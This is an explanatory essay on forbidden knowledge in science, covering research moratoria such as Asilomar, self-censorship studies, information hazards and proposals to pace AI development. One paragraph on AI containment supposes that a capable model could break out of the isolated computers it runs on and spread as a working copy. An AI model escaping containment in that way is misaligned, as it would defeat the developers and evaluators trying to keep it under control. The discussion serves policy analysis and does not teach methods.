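# Forbidden knowledge in science and limits on dangerous AI research

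## The idea of forbidden knowledge and the arguments over it

Forbidden knowledge is knowledge that people consider too dangerous, sensitive or taboo to produce or share. The idea is much older than science. In Greek poetry and Genesis, people suffer for gaining something a god had kept from them, and the phrase still sounds religious. In the sociology and ethics of science, it refers more practically to research that somebody (a government, a journal editor, often the researcher) thinks should not be done or shared. The standard examples are weapons physics, the making of viruses and, more recently, some work on artificial intelligence.

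In *Forbidden Knowledge*, a study of working scientists, Kempner, Merz and Bosk (2011) defined the term as knowledge "considered too sensitive, dangerous, or taboo to produce". Thilo Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, applied this definition to AI and extended it to cover sharing as well as producing knowledge. This matters because a ban on sharing knowledge, unlike a ban on producing it, leaves someone in possession of it. Hagendorff's version is close to what Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, called an information hazard, a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm or enables someone to cause it.

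### Why forbid, and what to forbid

Hagendorff separates three grounds for forbidding knowledge. The first is the nature of the knowledge, which may be considered God's business or too sacred to look into, whatever use people make of it. This ground is mostly religious, and no safety measure can address it. The second is the method. Nazi doctors at Dachau studied survival in cold water by freezing prisoners. The objection is to the freezing, so a researcher who could learn the same facts harmlessly would be free to do so. The third is consequences, meaning what people could do with the knowledge. Hagendorff deals only with this ground, and most disputes about dangerous research concern it. It is also the least stable of the three, because consequences depend on things that change, such as whether a vaccine exists or who else already has the knowledge.

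Kempner and colleagues found only two types of forbidden knowledge in the older literature: knowledge that researchers could get only by unacceptable means, and knowledge that would give humans powers thought to belong to God alone. They connect the second type with several earlier writers, including the philosopher Carl Cohen, who asked in 1977 when society may stop research. In the abstract of Kempner's later chapter, *The production of forbidden knowledge*, the second type has become "consequentialist", meaning knowledge considered dangerous. This shift from sacrilege to danger is easy to miss. When a US Senate subcommittee met in 1997 to discuss cloning, Senator Christopher Bond opened by warning against trying "to play God". He was objecting to the nature of the knowledge, so evidence that cloning was safe would not have answered him. Kempner and colleagues add that what counts as forbidden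 knowledge changes with culture and political climate.

A prohibition, whatever its grounds, has to restrict an activity, and there are three candidates: inquiry, which is doing the research; publication, which is telling others the result or the method; and release, which is handing over what the research produced, such as a virus sample, a program or a trained AI model. Researchers can publish without releasing. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built Pluribus, a program that beat professionals at six-player poker. They published a paper on it with pseudocode, an outline of an algorithm in simplified notation, but kept back the working code because they thought the risk of releasing it outweighed the benefits. Hagendorff, who describes this case, also sets out a finer scale of eight grades, from the mere idea through the concept paper, pseudocode, the detailed paper, training data, trained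 models and source code to the ready-made product. The further along that scale researchers go, the less skill others need to repeat or misuse their work.

### Four stories

In Genesis, God tells Adam not to eat from the tree of the knowledge of good and evil, on pain of death. Eve eats from it, and then Adam does. They see that they are naked, and God drives them out of the garden into a life of toil, pain and eventual death. Their offence is disobedience, and neither of them plans to use the knowledge to harm anyone.

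In Hesiod's telling, Zeus hides fire from mankind, and the Titan Prometheus steals it in a fennel stalk. Zeus chains him up and sends an eagle to eat his liver. He punishes mankind separately by sending Pandora, who opens a jar and releases the evils of the world. Fire is more a power than a piece of information, and much of the punishment falls on people who had no part in the theft.

Faust, the scholar of German legend, has worked through the lawful sciences and wants more, so he turns to magic, which his religion forbids, and signs away his soul to the devil. Unlike Adam or Pandora, he knows the terms beforehand. Christopher Marlowe's Faustus goes to hell for the bargain, though Goethe's Faust ends up in heaven.

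In Mary Shelley's 1818 novel *Frankenstein*, nobody forbids Victor Frankenstein's research. He works out how to give life to dead matter, makes a creature and runs away from it the same night. Everyone else shuns the creature too, and it later kills Frankenstein's young brother, his closest friend and his bride. Readers still disagree over whether Frankenstein's fault was making the creature or abandoning it. He also tries to set limits himself, but too late, when he tears apart a second creature before finishing it and refuses to tell the explorer Robert Walton how he made the first.

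These are four different offences, so a lesson from one does not carry over to the others. In Eden and on Olympus, a god who knows more than the offenders issues the ban. Kempner and colleagues, citing the philosopher Deborah Johnson, point out that scientists have no all-knowing authority to tell them what to leave alone. Frankenstein's position is much closer to theirs, because he has no rule to break and nobody is watching him.

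### Shattuck's book and its critics

The literary scholar Roger Shattuck used these stories to make an argument about modern culture in *Forbidden Knowledge: From Prometheus to Pornography* (1996). Shattuck, a combat pilot in the Second World War, flew over the ruins of Hiroshima soon after the bombing, believing the bomb had probably saved his life by sparing him the invasion of Japan. A 1997 review in The New York Review of Books traces the book to that flight and to the worry that curiosity has outrun "our lagging capacity to deal with the results".

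Shattuck argues that curiosity is an appetite, as liable to excess as lust, and that Western culture long taught people to restrain it. From the Romantics on, writers made heroes of people who defied that restraint. For example, they kept Prometheus but left out Pandora, which Shattuck calls cutting the myth in two. In an extract reprinted by Mars Hill Audio, he uses the Greek word *pleonexia* for the refusal of any limit, and finds it in both Faust and Frankenstein. He admits that most people find this refusal hard not to admire.

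He sorts forbidden knowledge into six categories:

- inaccessible or unattainable knowledge
- knowledge that divine, religious, moral or secular authority prohibits
- dangerous, destructive or unwelcome knowledge
- fragile, delicate knowledge
- "knowledge double-bound"
- ambiguous knowledge

The American Conservative's *What Can I Know?*, a later and sympathetic reading, explains Shattuck's fifth category as the impossibility of knowing something fully from the inside and the outside at once. For example, a juror who enters completely into a murderer's mind may lose the ability to judge the murder. The idea is interesting for novels and trials, but the categories that matter for laboratories are prohibited and dangerous knowledge. Shattuck's full scheme is much broader than a science policy could use.

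Shattuck discusses five cases in considering limits on science. According to Plutarch, Archimedes built the engines that held off the Roman siege of Syracuse but left no treatise on them because he thought engineering vulgar. In the 1970s, biologists paused some experiments with recombinant DNA, which is spliced together from different organisms. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court upheld Virginia's forced sterilisation of Carrie Buck, whom the state had labelled feeble-minded. Heinrich Himmler's Lebensborn programme ran maternity homes to increase births of children the SS considered racially valuable. The Human Genome Project, still under way when Shattuck wrote, aimed to read the entire human genetic sequence.

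*Buck v. Bell* and Lebensborn are weak support for limits on inquiry. Both were wrongs that states committed on the basis of bad science, so there was no discovery to suppress, and Carrie Buck needed a court willing to protect her. The two cases do show that confident and respectable people can be badly wrong about science, which is how The New York Review of Books uses them. Archimedes fits the subject better because he built and used his machines without publishing, though Plutarch attributes this to snobbery rather than caution.

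Some reviewers doubted Shattuck's move from literature to science. Kirkus Reviews (1996) praised the chapters on Milton and Melville but found him "less persuasive" on the atomic bomb and the genome. The New York Review of Books thought the links between his sexual, psychological and scientific material could be strained, and noted that he offered no prescriptions. But the same reviewer defended the move into science because it set the book apart from ordinary quarrels over censorship. David Shi (1996) sided with Shattuck in a review for The Christian Science Monitor, *Why a Moral Society Should Put Limits on Unfettered Inquiry*, and accepted that limits might come from law, traditional morality, conscience or professional standards. *Exultant Abnegation*, a review in the religious journal First Things, also defended the book. It called the pages on science "measured and subtle" and highlighted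 an anecdote about geneticists at a conference who show no doubts about their work until a lawyer explains their legal liability and the room goes silent. This reviewer, too, found little practical advice.

Shattuck proposes a kind of Hippocratic oath for scientists and asks who "could or should bind our scientists to a mast", as Odysseus had his crew bind him so that he could hear the Sirens safely. The comparison is imperfect, because Odysseus gave the order himself and knew in advance what the Sirens were. Shattuck's final position is milder than his title, *Forbidden Knowledge*, suggests. He writes that scientific knowledge "is not forbidden in and of itself", and that the problem is that those who pursue it fail to control how others apply it. This argument rests on consequences and doesn't depend on myths such as that of Odysseus.

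### The argument for limits

Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some knowledge enables people to do grave harm.
2. Once the knowledge exists, nobody can prevent the harm.
3. Somebody is able to stop the production of the knowledge.
4. So somebody should stop it.

The argument for limits also needs the premise that the harm averted is greater than the good the knowledge would have done, including any help it would have given people defending themselves. Advocates of limits often leave this premise out.

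The bombing of Hiroshima makes Premise 1 hard to deny. Hagendorff's other example is the laboratory synthesis of poliovirus, reported in 2002, which led to fears of bioterrorism.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which is false in many cases. People who find a flaw in a piece of software commonly tell the maker first and publish after a patch is ready, which mostly prevents harm. Hagendorff accepts this but doubts that every harmful use of machine learning can be patched. One of his examples is DeepNude, a program that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. Its developers stopped offering it shortly after release, but people went on using it through other websites. However, this example supports a narrower claim than premise 2, because the developers lost control of DeepNude by releasing it. If a result is harmless while it is kept secret, the argument justifies secrecy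 but not limits on the research. To justify those limits, an advocate has to show that secrecy will fail or that the work is dangerous while it is being done.

Premise 3 is a claim about institutions. Journal editors can refuse a paper, but companies do much research outside academic publishing, and anyone can post a preprint without full peer review. Hagendorff quotes mathematicians' typical answer when asked about publishing an algorithm that would break encryption: "It's my right to publish whatever mathematical work I do." Governments have more power, but using it can have side effects. According to Hagendorff, mandatory reporting may push some research into secrecy, export controls may create black markets, and keeping a technology behind one licensed gateway concentrates power in a few organisations.

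### Objections and replies

A common objection is that the law should punish harmful uses of knowledge, not the research that produces it. This is largely right for basic research. Hagendorff agrees that restricting foundational work in machine learning would be a mistake, because the field has countless purposes. He would consider limits only on very specific strands of applied research, such as synthetic media, and even those trouble him because they cut into scientific freedom. Shattuck replies that the frontier between pure and applied science is "a phantom that appears on many maps", and he offers the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer as someone who crossed it. Hagendorff's scale of availability gives a better reply. Misusing an idea takes a great deal of work, which many people might decline to do, whereas misusing a ready-made product takes almost none. Punishment after the fact also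 works only if the police can find the culprit and the damage is small enough for a court to deal with.

Others object that nobody can foresee the consequences of knowledge before having it. Kempner and colleagues raise this as a difficulty in drawing the boundary, and mention Galileo and Darwin among those whose ideas met resistance and then changed how people saw the world. Edward Teller, who led the American work on the hydrogen bomb, went further and denied that ignorance is ever preferable to knowledge, "especially if the knowledge is terrible". His position does not follow from uncertainty about consequences, because the benefits would be as unknowable as the harms. A preference for more knowledge has to rest on something else, presumably the good record of science so far, most of which comes from a time when no single result could kill millions.

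Researchers can foresee the consequences of their work to varying degrees. In 2013, the psychologist Michal Kosinski and colleagues warned of the "considerable negative implications" of their own work on predicting private traits from people's online behaviour. Deborah Johnson argued in a 1999 article that people who decide what to forbid and people who decide what to fund both have only partial knowledge, and that both choices express values. She concluded that arguing over prohibitions distracts from the larger question of who steers science and how.

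In work from 1997 and in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher considered research into whether a disadvantaged group is naturally less able in some respect. He imagined a society where people tend to overrate any evidence for the hypothesis and would treat the group worse if they believed it more firmly. A finding in favour would then do damage, while a finding against would do little good because the prejudice would survive it. The group can therefore expect to lose from the inquiry before anyone has collected any data, and Kitcher concluded that researchers in such a society have a moral duty not to pursue the question. He did not want a legal ban, because it would look like the suppression of an awkward truth and strengthen the belief it was meant to weaken. The argument depends heavily on its two assumptions about the public, which are empirical claims,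 and a critic can reject it by disputing either. But it does show that people can sometimes foresee the consequences of research without knowing what it will find. It also distinguishes a reason for a scientist to abstain from a reason for the state to forbid the research, which are easily confused.

The most popular objection is probably that someone else will do the research anyway. Hagendorff first answers that moral conduct is contagious, so a researcher who abstains sets an example, while the attitude "others will do it" spreads a general lack of accountability. The studies he cites for this include one on neighbours who copy each other's solar panels and one on shifts to sustainable diets. Those situations are very different from a race between laboratories, where one group's restraint gives another a chance to be first. His second, stronger answer is that discoveries are not inevitable,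 so the objection should be only that others "might do it with a certain likelihood".

If the chance that another group makes the discovery anyway is *q*, abstaining removes a share 1 − *q* of the expected harm. When *q* is nine in ten, abstaining still removes a tenth of that harm, which matters a good deal if the harm is a catastrophe. But it also removes the same share of the expected benefits, since a rival's discovery would bring those too. A high *q* therefore reduces the harm prevented and the benefits lost in the same proportion, without changing which is larger. The researcher's personal loss, which Hagendorff describes as lost reputation in a profession that rewards long publication lists, stays the same. So the same sacrifice achieves less when a rival is more likely to make the discovery. Abstaining may still be useful if it delays the discovery and somebody uses the time to prepare.

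Hagendorff is inconsistent about whether to limit research itself. He writes that researchers have an ethical duty to refrain from conducting or publishing research in certain areas, but elsewhere concludes that limits should apply to how scientists share results, not to legitimate inquiry. He also grants that other institutes may make the same discovery and publish it, so in many cases dangerous methods will become available sooner or later. He recommends combining some abstention and some secrecy with public education about the risks. He notes that only education can be applied everywhere, because it does not depend on the restraint of people with harmful motives.

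## How scientists limit their own research

Scientists already avoid a good deal of research, usually without being told to. Self-censorship is a researcher's own decision not to study, report or name something that no formal rule forbids. It is hard to measure because few people record the experiments they decided against, so the sociologist Joanna Kempner asked researchers directly.

### What researchers avoid

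In 2002 and 2003, Kempner's team solicited 95 academics, mostly at top-ranked US universities, and she interviewed 41 of them. Ten were sociologists, nine were microbiologists and nine studied drug and alcohol use. Only one was a computer scientist. Kempner, Clifford Perlis and Jon Merz published the first results in the journal Science in 2005. The fuller analysis that Kempner and colleagues published in 2011 includes the responses to four statements of principle:

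| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists have a responsibility to seek and report the truth regardless of its implications | 28 | 5 |
| Society has the right to limit what scientists study and how | 23 | 15 |
| An editor should reject a paper if the data came from unethical methods | 36 | 4 |
| An editor should reject a paper if the results clash with societal norms | 2 | 37 |

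Of the 41 people, 28 agreed with one of the first two statements and 23 with the other, so at least ten agreed with both, though the two are hard to reconcile. Most accepted that an editor may reject a paper because of how the researchers got their data, but almost nobody accepted rejecting one for its findings.

About half of the scientists felt constrained by formal limits, such as the restrictions on funding for stem cell research, and even more felt constrained by unwritten ones, according to CBS News' *Scientific Method*. HealthDay's *Scientists Shy Away From Controversial Research* (2005) adds that 42% said critics had targeted their work. In the 2011 analysis, 39% said that they or their colleagues had decided not to pursue or publish something because it contradicted accepted views in their discipline.

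Kempner and colleagues found that researchers learn what to avoid largely from cautionary tales about colleagues who got into public trouble. One alcohol researcher thought it "unwise" to study in the United States whether alcoholics can learn to drink in moderation, though researchers in other countries often did. He knew of a colleague who lost state funding over such a study and left the field. Another researcher's group repeatedly discussed and dropped a plan to reward cocaine users with vouchers for clean urine samples. The researcher believed the treatment worked very well, and nobody had told the group to stop, but he could picture the story on the front page of the local paper.

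Even a single critic can have this effect. An activist accused one psychologist of "murderous behavior" because his anonymous survey could not identify HIV-positive people who had unsafe sex. The psychologist had official support, but he became more inclined to ask about incidents from years earlier, which he would be less obliged to report. But a neuroscientist in the sample said arguments with animal rights activists had made laboratories more careful about how they treat animals.

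*The Chilling Effect* (Kempner, 2008) followed up a public controversy over research grants. In July 2003, Congressman Patrick Toomey tried to cancel five grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Four were for studies of sexual behaviour. His amendment failed by two votes. That October, a congressional staffer mistakenly sent the NIH a much longer list, naming 157 researchers. A conservative lobbying group later said it had compiled the list. The NIH reviewed the grants and defended all of them, and nobody lost funding.

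Kempner surveyed the researchers in 2006, and 82 of the 162 replied. Of these, 51% said they now removed risky words such as "gay" or "needle-exchange" from their grant applications. One wrote, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". Another 24% reported going further, with 7% reframing studies to make them less sensitive and 17% dropping them. Four people changed jobs or left the country. About 10% said the attack had strengthened their commitment to the work, but they also censored themselves.

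These samples are small, and the people in them were describing their own motives. The survey replies came about three years after the events, and Kempner says they cannot show that the controversy caused the changes. She had no comparison group of similar researchers who had not been attacked. The people who replied may also not be typical, and the bias could run in either direction, since three people declined to take part for fear of a subpoena while eight were enthusiastic about the study. The change of wording also made it harder to check whether funding for sexuality research had fallen, because a keyword search would now miss some grants.

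Later work on self-censorship deals mostly with psychology. Cory Clark and 38 co-authors argued in *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* that scientists often suppress research to protect themselves, their colleagues or vulnerable groups. Mentors, for example, may give friendly warnings that a topic will damage a career. In an Undark interview, *The Threat of Self-Censorship in Science*, Clark said that when researchers hold back for fear of harming society, "we don't know if their harm concerns are accurate". The survey *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* found that more conservative professors censored themselves more on every taboo conclusion it covered, with correlations of 0.20 to 0.35. The correlations are modest, but they suggest that fear of colleagues influences these decisions as well as concern about harm.

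Only one of the 41 interviewees was a computer scientist, so none of this is direct evidence about AI. But the same mechanism may apply there. Researchers avoid a topic after seeing somebody suffer for it, so they avoid controversial topics, which are not necessarily the dangerous ones. A paper on guessing people's sexual orientation from photographs would probably cause its author much more trouble than a paper on making AI training cheaper, though cheaper training could bring many more dangerous abilities within reach. Informal limits are therefore likely to stop some harmless AI research and allow some of the most dangerous. What frightens people also changes over time. Kempner told HealthDay in 2005, "Thirty years ago, recombinant DNA was really scary, and now it's stem cell research."

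### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Fear of recombinant DNA led to the best-known moratorium in science, an agreed, temporary halt to a defined kind of research. In the early 1970s, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was joining DNA from different organisms, including SV40, a virus that can cause tumours. Robert Pollack, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor, worried that such DNA might get into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg couldn't be certain his staff were safe, so he held off. This account comes from the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

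By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli* on a plasmid, a small piece of DNA that the bacterium copies along with its own. Other scientists soon asked for plasmids. Berg recalled in Time's *DOOMSDAY* that he was "really shocked" when some of them planned the tumour virus experiment he had given up.

Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter in Science in July 1974. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), they asked scientists everywhere to join them in putting off two types of experiment:

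- making new plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not already have
- linking DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself, such as a plasmid

They asked only for caution about joining other animal DNA to bacterial plasmids. They also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay worthwhile work. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine and Berg both say that everyone observed the moratorium.

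About 150 people attended the meeting in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Lawyers warned the scientists that if they did not take the lead, less sympathetic outsiders would, one attendee recalled in Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025). James Watson had signed the letter, but at the meeting he heckled that nobody could even measure the risks.

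The conference agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work should resume under safeguards. The organisers' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended matching containment to the estimated risk of each experiment. It described four levels, from ordinary laboratory hygiene to sealed rooms with airlocks and showers. Work with bacteria that already swap genes in nature could go ahead at the lowest level. Experiments with DNA from warm-blooded animals, which might contain hidden viruses, required the third level and also had to use bacteria and plasmids that could barely multiply outside the laboratory. These weakened organisms were important because they made safety less dependent on walls and careful staff. A few experiments stayed off limits, including cloning toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous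 microbes.

The NIH turned these proposals into guidelines in July 1976, with physical containment levels P1 to P4 and biological containment levels EK1 to EK3. At EK2, on average no more than about one bacterium in 100 million was supposed to survive outside the laboratory. At EK3, researchers also had to verify this by feeding the bacteria to animals. Congress, states and cities considered laws, but the National Library of Medicine describes none that passed. The NIH funded most of the research and could withhold its money from anyone who ignored the guidelines.

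It then relaxed the rules as experience accumulated. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reported that scientists had done millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health, and that most such work was by then unregulated. Some of it had reached high school classrooms. There was probably never going to be a disaster for the moratorium to prevent, so this record doesn't show that the moratorium worked, although it is sometimes cited as a success. It does show that scientists can agree on strict rules while they know little and loosen them when they learn more. The initial pause was also short, lasting about seven months from the letter to the conference.

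### Critics and defenders

In 2025, about 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025) reports that the historian Luis Campos, one of the 2025 organisers, described three competing ways of remembering the original. Some people see it as a model of responsible self-government, others as a needless disruption of science, and others as a self-serving attempt by an elite to escape regulation.

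Scientists have complained that precautions disrupt research for as long as the precautions have existed. At a 1973 meeting on laboratory hazards, Francis Black of Yale argued that anyone who believed in the mission of controlling cancer ought "to accept some risk", according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. Berg also came to regret the political controversy that followed, which he called "nightmarish and disastrous" in a letter to a senator quoted in Distillations, a history of science magazine.

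Critics of the elite can point to who attended the meeting. Cobb (2025) notes in *Money and murder* that the participants were mostly American scientists. In *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, Cobb (2025) adds that few were women, almost all were white and none came from China or the Global South. He also describes a conflict of interest. A few weeks before the meeting, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco had secretly sought a patent on a key technique developed by Cohen and Boyer, who had both signed the 1974 letter. Cobb thinks that if this had come out at the time, the whole exercise would have looked like a way of getting rich.

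The participants also left out deliberate misuse, including weapons, and discussed how to stop microbes from escaping by accident. An international treaty had apparently settled the question of biological weapons, but the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret weapons programme, and Cobb says that members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved.

Another omission was the ethics of engineering plants, animals and people. Berg and Singer replied that they had left this out on purpose, because time was short and such uses were still speculative. They added that the public debate had built support for a measured approach and helped avoid restrictive laws. The reply is reasonable on ethics, since safety was the urgent question and others could take up human genetic engineering later. It does not answer the point about weapons, because containment does not stop someone who intends to release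 the microbe. It also would not satisfy Hurlbut (2025), who argues in *Taking responsibility* that self-regulation protected scientists' autonomy in the short run but eventually bred distrust.

The anniversary meeting had a much broader membership but produced weaker commitments. Participants published 27 "entreaties", each of which needed the support of only 10% of them. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) contrasts these entreaties with the promise scientists made in 1975 to restrain themselves, which the NIH could turn into rules. An entreaty is a request for others to act, so its signatories have promised nothing that a regulator could adopt.

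### Pausing AI research

Berg doubted that the Asilomar model would work as well for later disputes, such as those over stem cells and genetically modified crops. In an essay reposted by the biology blog Sandwalk (2007), he pointed out that in the 1970s the public learned of the danger suddenly, from the scientists doing the research. Many warnings about AI also come from people who work on it. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

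By Making Science Public's standard, this letter is closer to the appeals of 2025 than to the promise of 1974. Berg and his co-signers could stop their own experiments, whereas an employee can refuse to work on a project but cannot commit the company to stopping it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has more power to make that commitment. He opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he called for a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The law would also require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training.

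Enforcement would be harder than it was in 1976. Michael Imperiale, a biologist at the University of Michigan, told Michigan Public that the number of people doing recombinant DNA work was then "very tiny", which made it possible to control. Few companies can train the most advanced AI models, so the numbers are still manageable. But investors and customers fund these companies, so no public funder can restrain them by threatening to withdraw a grant. The remaining options are legislation, which the biologists avoided, and an agreement between countries, without which companies elsewhere could carry on. A law proposed by a leading company also raises the suspicion that Cobb describes in the patent affair. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

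Cobb argues that society has to debate a technology before it is commercialised, and he thinks it is already too late for AI, which large financial interests now protect. Mirror life is a better candidate for an early halt. These hypothetical organisms, built from mirror images of natural molecules, might evade immune defences, and researchers have called for a moratorium before anyone has made any. Although supporting a law is much easier than obeying one, Amodei's proposal is some evidence that commercial success does not rule out support for limits.

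Scientists who call for a moratorium also have to specify which work must stop. In 1974, a biologist could usually tell whether an experiment was covered from which pieces of DNA it joined. "AI capabilities research", work that makes AI systems able to do more, has no such boundary, since it includes better data, cheaper training and much of ordinary software engineering. It is easier to specify a narrower subject, such as the cryptography research that the US National Security Agency reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause in 2026.

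Amodei avoids part of this difficulty by restricting an event, the use of a much stronger model to build its successor, rather than a subject of research. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as "much stronger" and what counts as helping to build a successor. A company near the threshold would have a reason to describe its model modestly, as Kempner's grant applicants did with their research. Evaluators inside the company could check the model itself instead of relying on the company's description.

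The precedent is weakest on containment. Biologists could resume work in 1975 because they had sealed laboratories and a plausible plan for weakened bacteria, and could test whether the bacteria survived outside. AI developers can run a model on isolated computers, but a model that is good at breaking into computer systems may also be good at getting out of one, and a copy that got out would be as capable as the original. Most models are also useful only when people connect them to other software. Nobody has an equivalent of EK2 for AI, which would be a measured and very small chance that a capable model will survive outside the laboratory.

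A wait could still give evaluators time to look for dangerous abilities. Berg's committee asked for a pause until scientists had evaluated the hazards or found ways to contain them, whereas Amodei suggests a set number of days. If evaluators found a serious problem on day 80 of a 90-day wait, the wait alone would delay the company by only ten more days. The proposed power to block risky training therefore matters more than the length of the wait.

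## Findings kept secret because they are dangerous

Once a researcher has a result, it is too late for a moratorium, and the researcher can only decide whether to publish it and in how much detail. Much of the vocabulary for this decision comes from Bostrom's *Information Hazards*. He uses "information hazard" for harmful truths that might spread as well as those that already have, so an unpublished finding counts if someone could leak or steal it.

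### Types of information hazard

Bostrom classifies hazards partly by the form the information takes. Four of his types are relevant here:

- A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon.
- An idea hazard needs no details. The idea of using fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer requires, and the news that somebody has succeeded also helps.
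- An attention hazard comes from pointing at something already public. There are countless ways to do harm, so anyone who singles out the most potent ones saves an attacker a long search.
- A template hazard comes from an example that others can imitate, such as the way an organisation runs its work.

Cutting the methods from a paper reduces a data hazard but leaves the idea in print. Suppression can also create an attention hazard, since an adversary who notices the attempt may conclude that the secret is valuable.

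Researchers can't use Bostrom's typology alone to decide when to withhold a finding. He catalogues harms but leaves open how common or serious they are and how they compare with the benefits of information. Two papers could contain equally dangerous data even if vaccine developers urgently need one and nobody needs the other. Researchers also have to know who could misuse the finding, who needs it for protection and whether anyone else is about to publish it.

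### Fission, bird flu and toxic molecules

In 1939, soon after German chemists reported splitting uranium atoms, the physicist Leo Szilard saw that if each split released spare neutrons, a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb might be possible. He asked Enrico Fermi in New York and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris not to publish their neutron measurements, because German physicists would read them. Fermi reluctantly agreed. Joliot-Curie refused, which was enough to defeat the plan. His group published in March and April, and the Americans then published too. Before the end of April, German scientists had written to their government about nuclear explosives.

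Physicists kept their results secret more successfully in 1940, when the war had made them more willing to do so and American journals agreed to hold papers back. Fermi withheld a measurement showing that graphite could work in a reactor, while German physicists, misled by their own measurement, relied on scarce heavy water. But the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, and in 1942 he wrote to Stalin about it.

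The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 replaced voluntary secrecy with a legal requirement. It made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment it exists, no matter who thinks of it, a rule later nicknamed "born secret". The government invoked the rule in 1979 to stop The Progressive magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but gave up after a newspaper published similar material.

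In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a stand-in for humans. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections. That December, a US government advisory board on biosecurity asked the journals Science and Nature to publish the conclusions without the methods. Fouchier had already described his result at a conference in September, so the request could keep only the details secret.

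Flu-monitoring laboratories and vaccine researchers were supposed to get the full details privately. Nobody had a system for choosing them, and export and freedom-of-information laws made one hard to set up. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing everything after a delay. In March, the board read revised manuscripts and changed its mind, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June. A redaction is hard to sustain when many defenders need the missing details and nobody can deliver them.

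In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and three colleagues reported that a model built to find medicines could propose thousands of toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons. They made none of the molecules. They published the finding to warn other people who build such models, many of whom had never considered misuse, but decided on their own to withhold the list of molecules and some technical details.

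This reduced the data hazard but left the other risks in place, since the article announced the idea and the press repeated it widely. Accepting them was probably reasonable, because governments with chemical weapons programmes had little need of the idea, proposing a molecule is much easier than making it, and developers who could restrict access to their models needed the warning. But nobody knows how many people first got the idea from the article.

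### Nondisclosure among alignment researchers

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Some alignment researchers withhold findings that have nothing to do with weapons, because a better understanding of how models reason could also help others build more powerful ones sooner. When researchers are unsure whether an idea is safe to share, an informal norm is to show it to a few trusted colleagues before posting it. Anthropic said in 2023 that, for the same reason, it generally does not publish work that makes AI more capable. But a company also gains from keeping such work from its competitors, so outsiders can't easily tell which motive is stronger.

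The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, turned the norm into a policy. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, its director, Nate Soares, announced that most results would be "nondisclosed-by-default", so staff would publish them only after an explicit decision to do so. He feared speeding up the development of dangerous AI, and he wanted researchers to follow ideas without stopping to ask whether they were safe to share. Soares hoped privacy would prevent the kind of self-censorship reported by Kempner's interviewees, who had dropped ideas for fear of publicity.

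The main objection to secrecy is that outsiders cannot correct work they cannot read. This is a serious problem in a field with few decisive experiments, where researchers rely heavily on criticism to find errors. Secrecy also makes it hard for donors to know whether an organisation is protecting an important result or has none.

In late 2020, MIRI reported that the research direction behind the policy had largely failed. Secrecy left other researchers with little to learn from the failure, though it did not necessarily cause it. In early 2024, MIRI put policy work and public communication ahead of research, and in 2025 Soares and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, published a book for a general audience, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI now depends on publicity, so it has much less use for the 2018 policy.

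### The encryption controls of the 1990s

Cryptographers have dealt with both voluntary and compulsory secrecy. In 1981, a group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that they voluntarily send papers to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency, before publication. In the 1990s, US export controls classed strong encryption software as a munition, and companies could usually export only weak versions, often with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. In 1995, the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message encrypted by the export version of the Netscape browser in about eight days.

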